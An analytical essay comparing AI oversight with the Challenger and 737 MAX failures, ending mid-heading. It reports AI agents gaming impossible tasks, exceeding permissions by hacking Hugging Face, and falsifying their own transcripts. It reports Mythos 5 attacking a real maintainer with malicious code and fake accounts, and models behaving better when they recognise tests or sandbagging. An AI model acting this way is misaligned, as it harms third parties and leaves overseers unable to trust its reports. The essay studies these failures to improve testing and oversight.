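The criminal case against Boeing ended without a conviction. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, a running summary of the case, prosecutors decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper fraud-prevention programme. A judge rejected the plea deal that followed, and in May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute. The court dismissed the charge that November, and in 2026 an appeals court rejected the families' petitions against the outcome. In a civil case, however, Finn (2026), in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, reported that the widow heard Boeing admit full responsibility for the Ethiopian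 crash in a public courtroom for the first time.

People did all of this concealing. MCAS activated in the simulator in front of the man who, by Boeing's account, later kept quiet about it. The two pilots gave themselves away in a chat they had not written for the regulator. People who investigate AI now depend on similar evidence when they read what a model writes to itself as it works.

Challenger and the 737 MAX both failed without intent, but the claim that such machines also fail visibly is true only of Challenger, whose fault was easy to see.

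### A bad sensor and a bad aim

One writer on an AI safety forum has called MCAS an aligned system that killed people, because it did what its designers wanted but acted on false data. The writer concludes that alignment isn't enough for safety, because an AI that meant well could still kill people by mistake.

Some of the objections are weak. It doesn't matter to the argument that MCAS was not an AI, because Boeing could in principle have built the same function with a neural network. Another objection is that the sensor was part of the system, so the system as a whole did not do what its designers intended. The writer accepts this but replies that an aligned AI inside a faulty system could do just as much damage.

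A better objection is that the designers would have wanted MCAS to ignore a false reading, so it wasn't aligned with what they really wanted. The writer answers that this judges MCAS by its results, whereas alignment is about what a system is trying to do. Others in the discussion objected that a car that runs someone over would then count as aligned too, since it does what its designers built it to do. One of them preferred to ask whether people would regret having deployed the system, and by that standard MCAS fails badly.

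The writer's conclusion is right, but MCAS is an awkward example of it. MCAS followed a fixed rule. It did not choose among ways of lowering the nose and had no representation of what Boeing wanted, so it is a stretch to say it was trying to do anything. The writer also largely blames the crashes on an unlikely situation, which understates Boeing's responsibility, because sensors fail and Boeing chose to rely on only one.

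A practical way to tell a bad sensor from a bad aim is to correct the information and see what the system does. With a true reading, MCAS would have stopped pushing the nose down. A misaligned AI with better information would pursue the wrong aim more effectively, and that information might include who was checking its work and how. So the repair to the MAX, which made MCAS compare two sensors, has no obvious equivalent for misalignment. Concealment is a concern with AI because a misaligned system may have an aim that people would block if they knew about it. MCAS had no such aim, so it had nothing to gain by hiding.

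### What the agents did in July 2026

The fullest evidence on whether an AI will tamper with the traces comes from the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what they learned from six days on site at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI that may be misaligned.

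OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and the messages the agents had sent one another. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators stated that, except in the places they marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model themselves, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well the company's safeguards had worked.

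From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be broken into through the specified weakness. Many agents therefore had tasks they could not complete honestly. They looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so some found that they could leave messages for other agents. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this unauthorised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

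About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were trying to find out how the test would score them, and some were looking for solutions to their tasks. They broke into the company's working systems and reached private data. They often wrote that they didn't have permission to do this, but nearly always carried on. One reasoned that its task was impossible and that other agents were doing the same thing. The investigators found one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious. A handful considered telling a human, but none did.

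This was misalignment, not just a mistake, because the agents understood the task's limits and still pursued a passing score by means the instructions ruled out.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, because they believed that an automated scorer would read them to check that the task had been solved in the permitted way. At least a fifth of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in this. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they examined. All were small tests and easy to spot. Some agents also showed interest in erasing what they had already done, but the investigators found no case in which this worked. They could not rule out having missed subtler falsifications.

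The agents put a lot of effort into fooling a scorer that read transcripts, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not using one. The agents had already worked out answers that would have earned full marks, and they could simply have submitted those.

Even so, in every case the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about falsifying transcripts was about the scorer, which was a program. They very seldom wrote about hiding from people. The clearest exceptions were a few misleading labels on harmful material that agents sent to Hugging Face. Those labels may have been meant for people there. In another case, an agent considered using a hijacked account to email a researcher and ask for access to some data. It asked the other agents first, and dropped the idea after one objected that this would mean manipulating a real person.

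A false entry can mislead a human investigator whether or not the agent had one in mind. But the intended reader matters a lot for predicting what the model will do next. An agent that has learned to cheat an automatic grader may have no wider tendency to hide things from people, and most of these agents openly wrote down what they were doing. AI agents have begun to falsify the records of their own behaviour, which neither the O-rings nor MCAS could do, but nobody has shown that these agents were making a sustained effort to deceive the people in charge of them.

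### How much the records can tell

In some ways an AI is easier to investigate than an aircraft. A flight recorder stores measurements and voices from the cockpit, and investigators have to infer what the pilots were thinking. After Challenger, the commission had two dozen earlier flights to study. Wijk and colleagues could read what hundreds of agents wrote as they decided to join the attack. They could trace messages to the agents that sent them, and estimated that they had records of a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board during the attack.

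The agents also didn't try to falsify the record of their reasoning. They seemed interested only in changing the record of their actions, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. The plan for a false entry was often in the same file as the entry. Anyone who argues that misaligned AI will be impossible to catch has to explain why this episode could be reconstructed in such detail, even though it involved more than a thousand agents and a good deal of dishonesty.

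One answer is that the investigators did not read most of the transcripts. Many were far too long, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the released OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. These analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. They made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were assessing. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". The investigators caught none of the analysts lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if one had.

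After the two accidents, people could interpret the evidence, such as the burnt rubber of the O-rings, without help from the kind of system they were investigating. If AI systems produce so much material that only AI can read it, a complete record is useful only to the extent that the AI reading it is reliable. Using a different company's model as the analyst might help, because it would be less likely to side with the agents it was reading about or to share their blind spots.

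The other weakness is that written reasoning is useful only when it reflects what the model is doing. Mills's sources told her that the most advanced internal models sometimes write a deceptive version of their reasoning for whoever is monitoring them. An agent that did this consistently would leave a record as long as the July records but much less informative. Records that the model can't alter, such as network traffic logs kept on a separate machine, would still show what it did, but not why it did it.

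### When people saw the fault and carried on

The reconstruction also came after the attack, and acting on the traces beforehand was harder. OpenAI's own timeline shows many earlier traces. Its agents had been leaving one another notes since May, during training, and a team at the company saw some of this at the time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test run where agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal system, and the staff who investigated found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the next day the agents had a new message board.

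OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand at that point how significant the messages between agents were. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it had not been running them on the test.

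If so, the July attack is more like Challenger than the usual contrast suggests. In both cases, the fault left traces and some people saw them, but the work continued. At NASA this happened more slowly, over four years of O-ring erosion.

The 132 days between the two MAX crashes are harder to excuse. Soon after the first crash, the FAA's training group learned that MCAS had activated on the flight and could do so across a much wider range of speeds than Boeing had told them. Boeing proposed changes to the software, and the FAA began to evaluate them. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, a figure the House committee's staff later revealed. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the changes.

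Until the repair was ready, Boeing and the FAA were relying on pilots, who now knew about MCAS, to cope with the fault. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS, as Fortune (2024) reported, but this did not prevent the second crash. The United States grounded the MAX three days later, on 13 March, when the fault had been public for months. The authorities had a likely cause, a warning to pilots and a repair on the way, and they had judged that this was enough to keep the MAX flying.

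This case shows that better monitoring of AI is not always enough. OpenAI's staff already had some of this evidence and had decided not to stop the run. A monitor that caught every message in June would have given them more of it, which would have helped only if OpenAI had decided beforehand what kind of finding required it to stop.

But concealment by the model would still make matters worse in a way neither accident shows. The flight records showing the danger of cold weather were genuine, so a more careful organisation could have read them correctly the night before Challenger's launch. If a model had falsified those records, even the most careful organisation would have reached the wrong conclusion, and checking them carefully might have made it more confident.

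### What would settle the question

The July investigation leaves open whether these agents would have deceived people if they had seen a reason to. Researchers could test this fairly directly by giving agents the same impossible tasks in a sealed environment, telling some that a program will read their transcripts and others that a person will. If the agents falsified far less for a human reader, the incident would look mostly like a problem with automatic grading. If they falsified just as much, the fact that their target in July was a scorer would be little reassurance. The experiment would have to account for evaluation awareness, since an agent that recognized the test might behave better than usual.

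Developers could also keep two records of everything an agent does, one of them out of its reach, and publish how often the two differ. The 7 per cent in July came from a sample of agents that had all found the message board, so it isn't a rate for AI agents in general. Measuring the rate in ordinary use for each new generation of models would show whether falsification becomes more common as models become more capable.

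It is harder to count the cases that nobody finds. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake, and their method carries over. Suppose one team looks for misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning and finds 40 incidents, while another works only from network logs and finds 30, and 20 incidents are on both lists. The team that read the reasoning caught 20 of the 30 incidents in the logs, or two-thirds. If it caught two-thirds of all incidents, there must have been about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so around ten incidents escaped both teams. (The numbers are invented.)

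The calculation assumes that incidents that are hard to find by one method are no harder than average to find by the other. A model that hid its actions well would break that assumption, because its best-hidden incidents would be missing from both lists and the estimate would be too low. Researchers would need some cases where they already know the answer. They could train models to misbehave secretly, mix them with ordinary ones and ask auditors to pick them out without being told which are which. The most useful result would be how the auditors' success rate changes as the planted models become more capable. If the rate stayed high, there would be much less reason to think that a misaligned AI is harder to inspect than a rocket booster.

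## What testing can establish before release

Auditors who search for planted faults are testing their own methods, but a developer also has to test the model itself before releasing it. Aerospace has an advantage here because its machines behave the same way in a test as in use, provided the conditions match. Engineers can also fire a rocket motor on a stand or throw dead birds into a running jet engine, while an AI company mostly has scores on set tasks and records of staged conversations. But physical tests have never been able to show that an airliner is as safe as the industry's own standard requires.

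### Three billion hours

The standard for critical aircraft systems allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour of use. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) calls this an "underappreciated engineering marvel".

Nobody can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion per hour by flying the aircraft and waiting. If a system has a chance p of failing in any hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). An engineer who has seen no failures can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below p only if a rate of p would produce that record less than 5 per cent of the time. That requires pn to be about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. If p is one in a billion, n is about three billion hours, which would take a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day more than 800 years.

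Engineers therefore calculate the figure from parts they can test. If a component fails once in 100,000 hours and its backup is equally reliable, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, well within the standard of once in a billion. This assumes they fail independently. If one failure in a thousand disables both, because of ice or a shared software flaw, the pair fails about once in a hundred million hours, ten times the permitted rate. Testers would struggle to measure that one in a thousand because they would have to observe thousands of failures.

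Airliners became extremely reliable, but John Downer argues in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that tests and calculations can't account for this. Each further step in reliability means allowing for events ten times rarer than before, such as an odd combination of weather and material that causes unexpected corrosion. Sooner or later, testers will overlook something important. Manufacturers measured what they could and learned the rest from decades of studying failures and near misses.

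In Downer's account, this worked because manufacturers changed their designs slowly, and often turned down new materials and layouts that promised a competitive advantage. When next year's airliner closely resembles this year's, the lessons of an old crash still apply. Regulators could never fully enforce that restraint, because someone has to judge whether a change counts as a light modification of an earlier design. Boeing made such a judgement about the 737 MAX. (Downer thinks the MAX crashes came from avoidable shortcomings in the design, not from the kind of obscure surprise that no test could catch.)

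AI developers replace their models too often to rely on an old model's record the way an airline relies on the record of an aircraft type. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was in use by June 2026, Mythos 5.1 followed in September, and Mythos 5.2 in November.

The shuttle had also flown only 24 times before Challenger's last launch, all without losing a crew. Solving (1 − p)^24 = 0.05 gives a p of about 0.12, so with 95 per cent confidence the record ruled out only a risk above 12 per cent per flight. If the risk was 1 in 100, as NASA's working engineers estimated, there was still a 79 per cent chance of 24 safe flights in a row. The record therefore gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, which would have taken about 300,000 safe flights to support.

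### What NASA and Boeing left out of their tests

In 1985, Thiokol engineers tested how cold affects an O-ring by squeezing one between metal plates, then drawing the plates apart to see whether the rubber stayed in contact. In a firing booster, the joint had to seal in well under a second. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still had not recovered when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

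Thiokol's tests of whole motors were more reassuring. It had fired four on the ground with seals at 47°F to 52°F, and no gas had got past the rings. But technicians had packed the putty in those motors, and Thiokol attributed the better result to the packing in its slides for the conference call before the launch. The Presidential Commission found that Thiokol fired its test motors horizontally and that nobody had required them to match the motors that flew. Nobody had fired one with seals near the temperature forecast for Challenger's launch.

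Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots responded when MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which examined the design after the second crash, Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause this. On a real flight, that reading also shook the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crews who died had far more to deal with than the pilots in the simulator.

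For both Challenger and the 737 MAX, someone could have compared the test plan with the conditions of use, seen what was missing, and run the missing test. AI developers also leave conditions out of their tests, and they can often fix this in the same way. That doesn't work if the model behaves differently because it is being tested, since developers can't run a test in which the model isn't being tested.

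### A thousand clean trials

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model is misaligned. It runs 1,000 trials, and the model behaves well in all of them. For simplicity, assume that an aligned model would always pass.

Suppose that a misaligned model would give itself away in 1 per cent of trials. It would then get through all 1,000 with a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 0.000043. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model with this clean record is misaligned is

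(0.1 × 0.000043) / (0.1 × 0.000043 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.000005,

or about 5 in a million. The developer has learned a great deal.

Now suppose that a misaligned model can recognise tests, and would pass the whole set 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.09.

After 1,000 clean trials, the chance that the model is misaligned has fallen from 10 per cent to about 9 per cent. Another 9,000 trials would not lower it further if the model recognised those as tests too.

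In practice, the developer won't know whether a misaligned model could recognise the tests. Suppose it thinks only one in a hundred could. The chance of misalignment after the clean trials is then about 1 in 1,000, some two hundred times higher than the first answer. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the unlikely case in which the model can recognise the tests. Engineers face the same problem with an aircraft part and its backup, where a rare failure that disables both matters more than the ordinary failures of each. Finding out whether a model can recognise tests is therefore far more useful than running more trials.

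### Volkswagen's cars

At least one conventional product has behaved well only during tests. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, describes how Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel engines to turn on their full emissions controls only in laboratory tests. On the road they emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides. The software detected laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which stays still when a car runs on rollers.

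In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads, where two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The researchers published their results in May 2014. Regulators confirmed that the same cars passed in the laboratory, and pressed Volkswagen for an explanation. In September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them.

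People designed Volkswagen's software to cheat on emissions tests, so there was code for investigators to find and there were employees who knew about it. The software was also crude and could not detect test instruments carried in the boot. An AI model may have read about AI testing in its training data, and it can work out that a situation looks staged without anyone writing a rule for detecting tests.

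Road testing a car that pollutes too much does little damage over a few days, but a developer can't give an AI a real opportunity to overpower people to see whether the AI takes it. Karnofsky compares the AI case to King Lear, whose daughters flattered him until he had given away his kingdom. For smaller kinds of misbehaviour, developers can do something like a road test by watching the model in ordinary use.

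### When a model mistakes real people for a test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw a model make the opposite mistake. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In the worst run, described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), the model targeted a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the maintainer's project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. AISI says nobody was harmed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions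 outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", so it might have sincerely believed they were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, checked this by replaying the incident. An agent can only hold so much text at once, so on a long task it periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and corrected the wording that made real people sound simulated. They also added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. The model continued from the edited summary, and a simulator without internet access supplied realistic responses. In separate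 runs, the researchers asked the model directly about what it was doing.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 runs out of 25. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. The gap between answers and actions was smaller when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, and it almost disappeared for some models. Still, a developer that tests a model's judgement by asking it questions could badly misjudge what it will do halfway through a difficult task.

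The researchers describe Mythos 5's thinking as a form of "motivated reasoning". The model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12 per cent of its answers, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although it was 2026. The researchers listed 15 faulty arguments of this kind, and all supported the conclusion that the target was simulated.

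Bad behaviour in a test still matters if the model had said that nothing around it was real, because models can believe this in real use too. Mythos 5 concluded that real people were not real, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that OpenAI's models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of internal traffic. A model that behaves badly whenever it thinks it is in a simulation will therefore sometimes behave badly in real use.

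Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how common such attacks were. They ran each of eight models between 200 and 500 times and recorded how often it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
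| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

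The two zeros in the table mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so it might well attack where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason. But even if we treat its 300 runs as independent, they only rule out an attack rate above about 1 per cent, and a rate just below that would still mean many attacks from a widely used model.

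The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. A model may therefore be able to recognise a test without thinking about it as it works. The researchers say they can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

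Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the responses it received were fabricated. Perhaps it attacked so often because it correctly believed that nobody was on the other end, although the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

### What developers have measured

Anthropic looks for test awareness inside its models as well as in what they write. During its automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's belief that it was being tested is connected to a definite choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the figures from the company's latest system card. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored at least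 6, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about what the models would have done if they had not suspected a test. That suspicion might have kept them from doing something serious in many of those transcripts, or in almost none. Without that information, a reader can't tell how much to discount the rest of the audit.

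One small experiment suggests that the discount could be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a programming task on which Fable 5.2, Anthropic's general-release model, often cheated. When the instructions began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line had hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. Anyone who measured Fable 5.2 only in tests that it recognised might therefore underestimate its cheating on this task by a factor of about five. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Because such measurements are expensive, the author tried only one change to the instructions, the one that had seemed most telling in an earlier post.

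The author at first found the new model almost unbelievably honest on a wider set of tasks, and suspected that the automatic grader's alarms were false. But closer inspection showed that the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when they deleted passages in which the model reasoned that it was in a test, and decreased when they inserted such passages into transcripts that had none. Neither change worked completely, perhaps because a model can keep some sense of being tested without writing it down. This is better evidence than a correlation between awareness and good behaviour, because the researchers changed only the awareness.

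A model that recognises a test can still misbehave during it. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw its highest rates of stated test awareness in Meta's Muse Spark. The model named Apollo in its reasoning and described scenarios as traps, but still acted covertly and deliberately underperformed.

Anthropic also monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use, which is closer to a road test. The model's *System Card* reports that this monitoring caught it getting around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs checked. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing an aim of its own. But Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at carrying out side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model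 may be harder to monitor, so the low figure is less reassuring than a low emissions reading from a car.

### What AI testers can do that Boeing could not

Testing an AI has advantages over testing an aircraft or a rocket motor. The tests are easier to repeat. Järviniemi and colleagues could run an exercise hundreds of times, whereas Thiokol had to build and burn a full-size motor for every firing. Every copy of a model is also identical, so the tested copy matches the deployed ones, whereas a test motor could have better putty than the motors that flew.

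The ability to replay events is an even bigger advantage. A model can start again from the same point with no memory of the last attempt. The AISI researchers restarted each model 225 times from the moment before the attack, changed the information it had and observed what happened. Accident investigators can put new pilots in a simulator, but those pilots won't be the people who were on board and will know something about the crash.

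Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic searches this activity for unspoken awareness of being tested, then studies what the model does when researchers suppress that awareness. Nobody could have disabled a Volkswagen's ability to detect an emissions test without first finding the relevant code.

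Finally, developers can search large numbers of old transcripts. After several Claude models got into outside systems during hacking tests, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described a search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Four in 481 million is not comparable with aviation's one in a billion, because in most of those transcripts the model had no chance to attack anyone.

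All this makes AI testing excellent at finding the first kind of fault in the Bayesian example, which shows up in a small share of trials whether or not the model recognises the test. Repeating tests helps little when the model does recognise them. Replay and internal readings are more useful then, but they also have limits. The AISI researchers relied heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning and had no clear way to verify it, and they left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because it was too suspicious of the simulation.

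### Arguing for safety instead of counting failures

A developer that can't establish safety by counting trials without failures can argue for it in a safety case. A safety case starts with a claim, such as that a reactor can survive the loss of its main pump, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with an argument and evidence. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Test results can be part of the evidence, alongside design calculations, limits on how people use the system and plans for monitoring it.

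In the example of the thousand trials, passing tests that a misaligned model can recognise leaves the developer's estimate of the chance of misalignment close to the initial 10 per cent. This suggests that a safety case for AI would also need either reasons to start from a lower estimate, such as evidence about what the training rewarded, or safeguards that would limit the harm if the model turned out to be misaligned.

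Researchers have sketched several such arguments. One is that the model isn't capable of causing the harm in question. METR relied mainly on this argument when it judged in October 2026 that the risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models was probably low. The argument stops holding as models become more capable, and it assumes that the model did not hide its abilities from the testers. Another argument is that safeguards around the model would stop it even if it tried to do harm.

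Feakins and colleagues, who have a background in safety assurance, think the safety cases written for alignment leave out most of the method used in other industries. Their main complaint is that these cases mostly start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to deploy because testers could not find anything wrong with it. In other industries, the work begins with a list of hazards before anyone builds the system and continues until the system is retired. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, they write, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

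Feakins and colleagues also have smaller complaints. One sketch offers evidence that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument for why that evidence is enough. Another proposal would turn safety cases into fixed standards, though a safety case should change along with the system. The group warns that a badly made safety case becomes "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision the company has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence from the start of development.

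The complaint about timing is fair, but it is harder to act on in AI than in aerospace. Nobody yet knows which training choices prevent hidden aims, so a record of careful decisions proves less. The AISI study offers one place to start. Its researchers suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when their reasoning was dishonest, but they could not check this without information about training that a developer has. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 already includes a review of training data that covers lying and attempts to game the reward.

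Reviewing records of which answers a model's training rewarded partly addresses Shlegeris's objection that a misaligned model can shape the evidence in its own safety case. The model can change its behavior in a test much more easily than it can change those records. This advantage shrinks if developers let models build the training tasks or check the records.

### Comparing tests with real use

The most useful thing to find out is whether models can tell tests from real work. Researchers could give a model an unlabelled mix of tests and tasks from actual use, ask it to sort them, and check whether its internal activity differs between the two. If neither method distinguished them better than chance, the developer could rely on something like the first calculation, which gave 5 in a million. Current models would probably do better than chance. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*,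 Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research in four models, but the two they checked for this ability could tell the tests from deployment when prompted to.

A model might recognise tests and still behave the same way. Developers could check this by running each audit twice, once normally and once with the model's test awareness suppressed, and they could publish the difference in behaviour. They would also need a control that disturbs the model just as much without affecting its test awareness, since crude interference could itself cause bad behaviour. If the difference stayed near zero across generations of models, it would matter much less that test awareness appeared in 43 per cent of audits.

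Researchers who plant models to test auditors could make some of them misbehave only when they detect no signs of testing, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran their full emissions controls only during tests. AISI has already run an auditing game to compare ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

The most direct check would be for a developer to publish a forecast before each release, based only on its tests, of how often the model will cheat, lie about its work or exceed its permissions in ordinary use. Outsiders with access to the monitoring records would then compare the forecast with what happened. Several accurate forecasts in a row would be good evidence that the tests measure the right thing. If real use kept turning out worse than forecast, outsiders would know roughly how far to discount the tests. This would work only for misbehaviour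 that is common enough to count and mild enough to survive. An attempt to escape human control might not appear in the records until it had succeeded, and a good forecasting record on small lies would be only indirect evidence about that risk.

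## Who outside the developer can refuse permission

Published forecasts would help outsiders judge a developer's tests, but they would not let anyone stop a release. Regulators certify airliners such as the 737 MAX, but no regulator certified the space shuttle. NASA owned it, flew it and decided for itself when it was safe. Nobody certifies AI either, so on this point the Challenger case is closer to AI than the 737 MAX case is.

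### How NASA cleared its own launches

Before each flight, the shuttle had a four-stage readiness review. The contractors first vouched for their own hardware. Reviews followed at the NASA centres that managed the contractors, then at the shuttle programme office in Houston, and finally at NASA headquarters. Nobody outside the programme had to approve the launch. Mulloy, who waived the launch constraint on the O-rings six times, managed the project that the constraint would have delayed.

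NASA had safety staff, but at Marshall the head of quality assurance reported to the director in charge of developing the hardware. The Presidential Commission had heard many hours of testimony before it noticed that no witness had mentioned the safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite any of them to the conference call the night before the Challenger launch.

After the Apollo fire of 1967, Congress set up an Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which could inspect NASA's work and give advice but could not stop a launch. A veto alone would probably not have saved Challenger. The panel had a very broad remit, and the commission judged that its efforts were not specific or immediate enough to prevent the accident. To refuse the launch for the right reason, the panel would have needed to know about the seals and the cold.

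NASA created a safety office after the commission told it to create one with direct authority across the agency. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external tank during launch and knocked a hole in the left wing. The design requirements prohibited such debris, but foam had hit the shuttle on most earlier flights, and managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance issue. Two flights before, foam had struck part of a booster, and managers chose not to classify this as an anomaly they had to resolve. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, as Lund had found himself trying to do in 1986.

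The board found that the new safety office had never received the direct authority the commission wanted, and that safety work was still funded by the programmes it was supposed to check. It recommended a technical authority within NASA that would decide on every waiver, get its money directly from headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board evidently thought an organisation could check itself better if the people who grant exceptions did not answer to the people who need them. An AI company could adopt that arrangement without waiting for a law, but its chief executive could also abolish it.

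### How the FAA shared its power with Boeing

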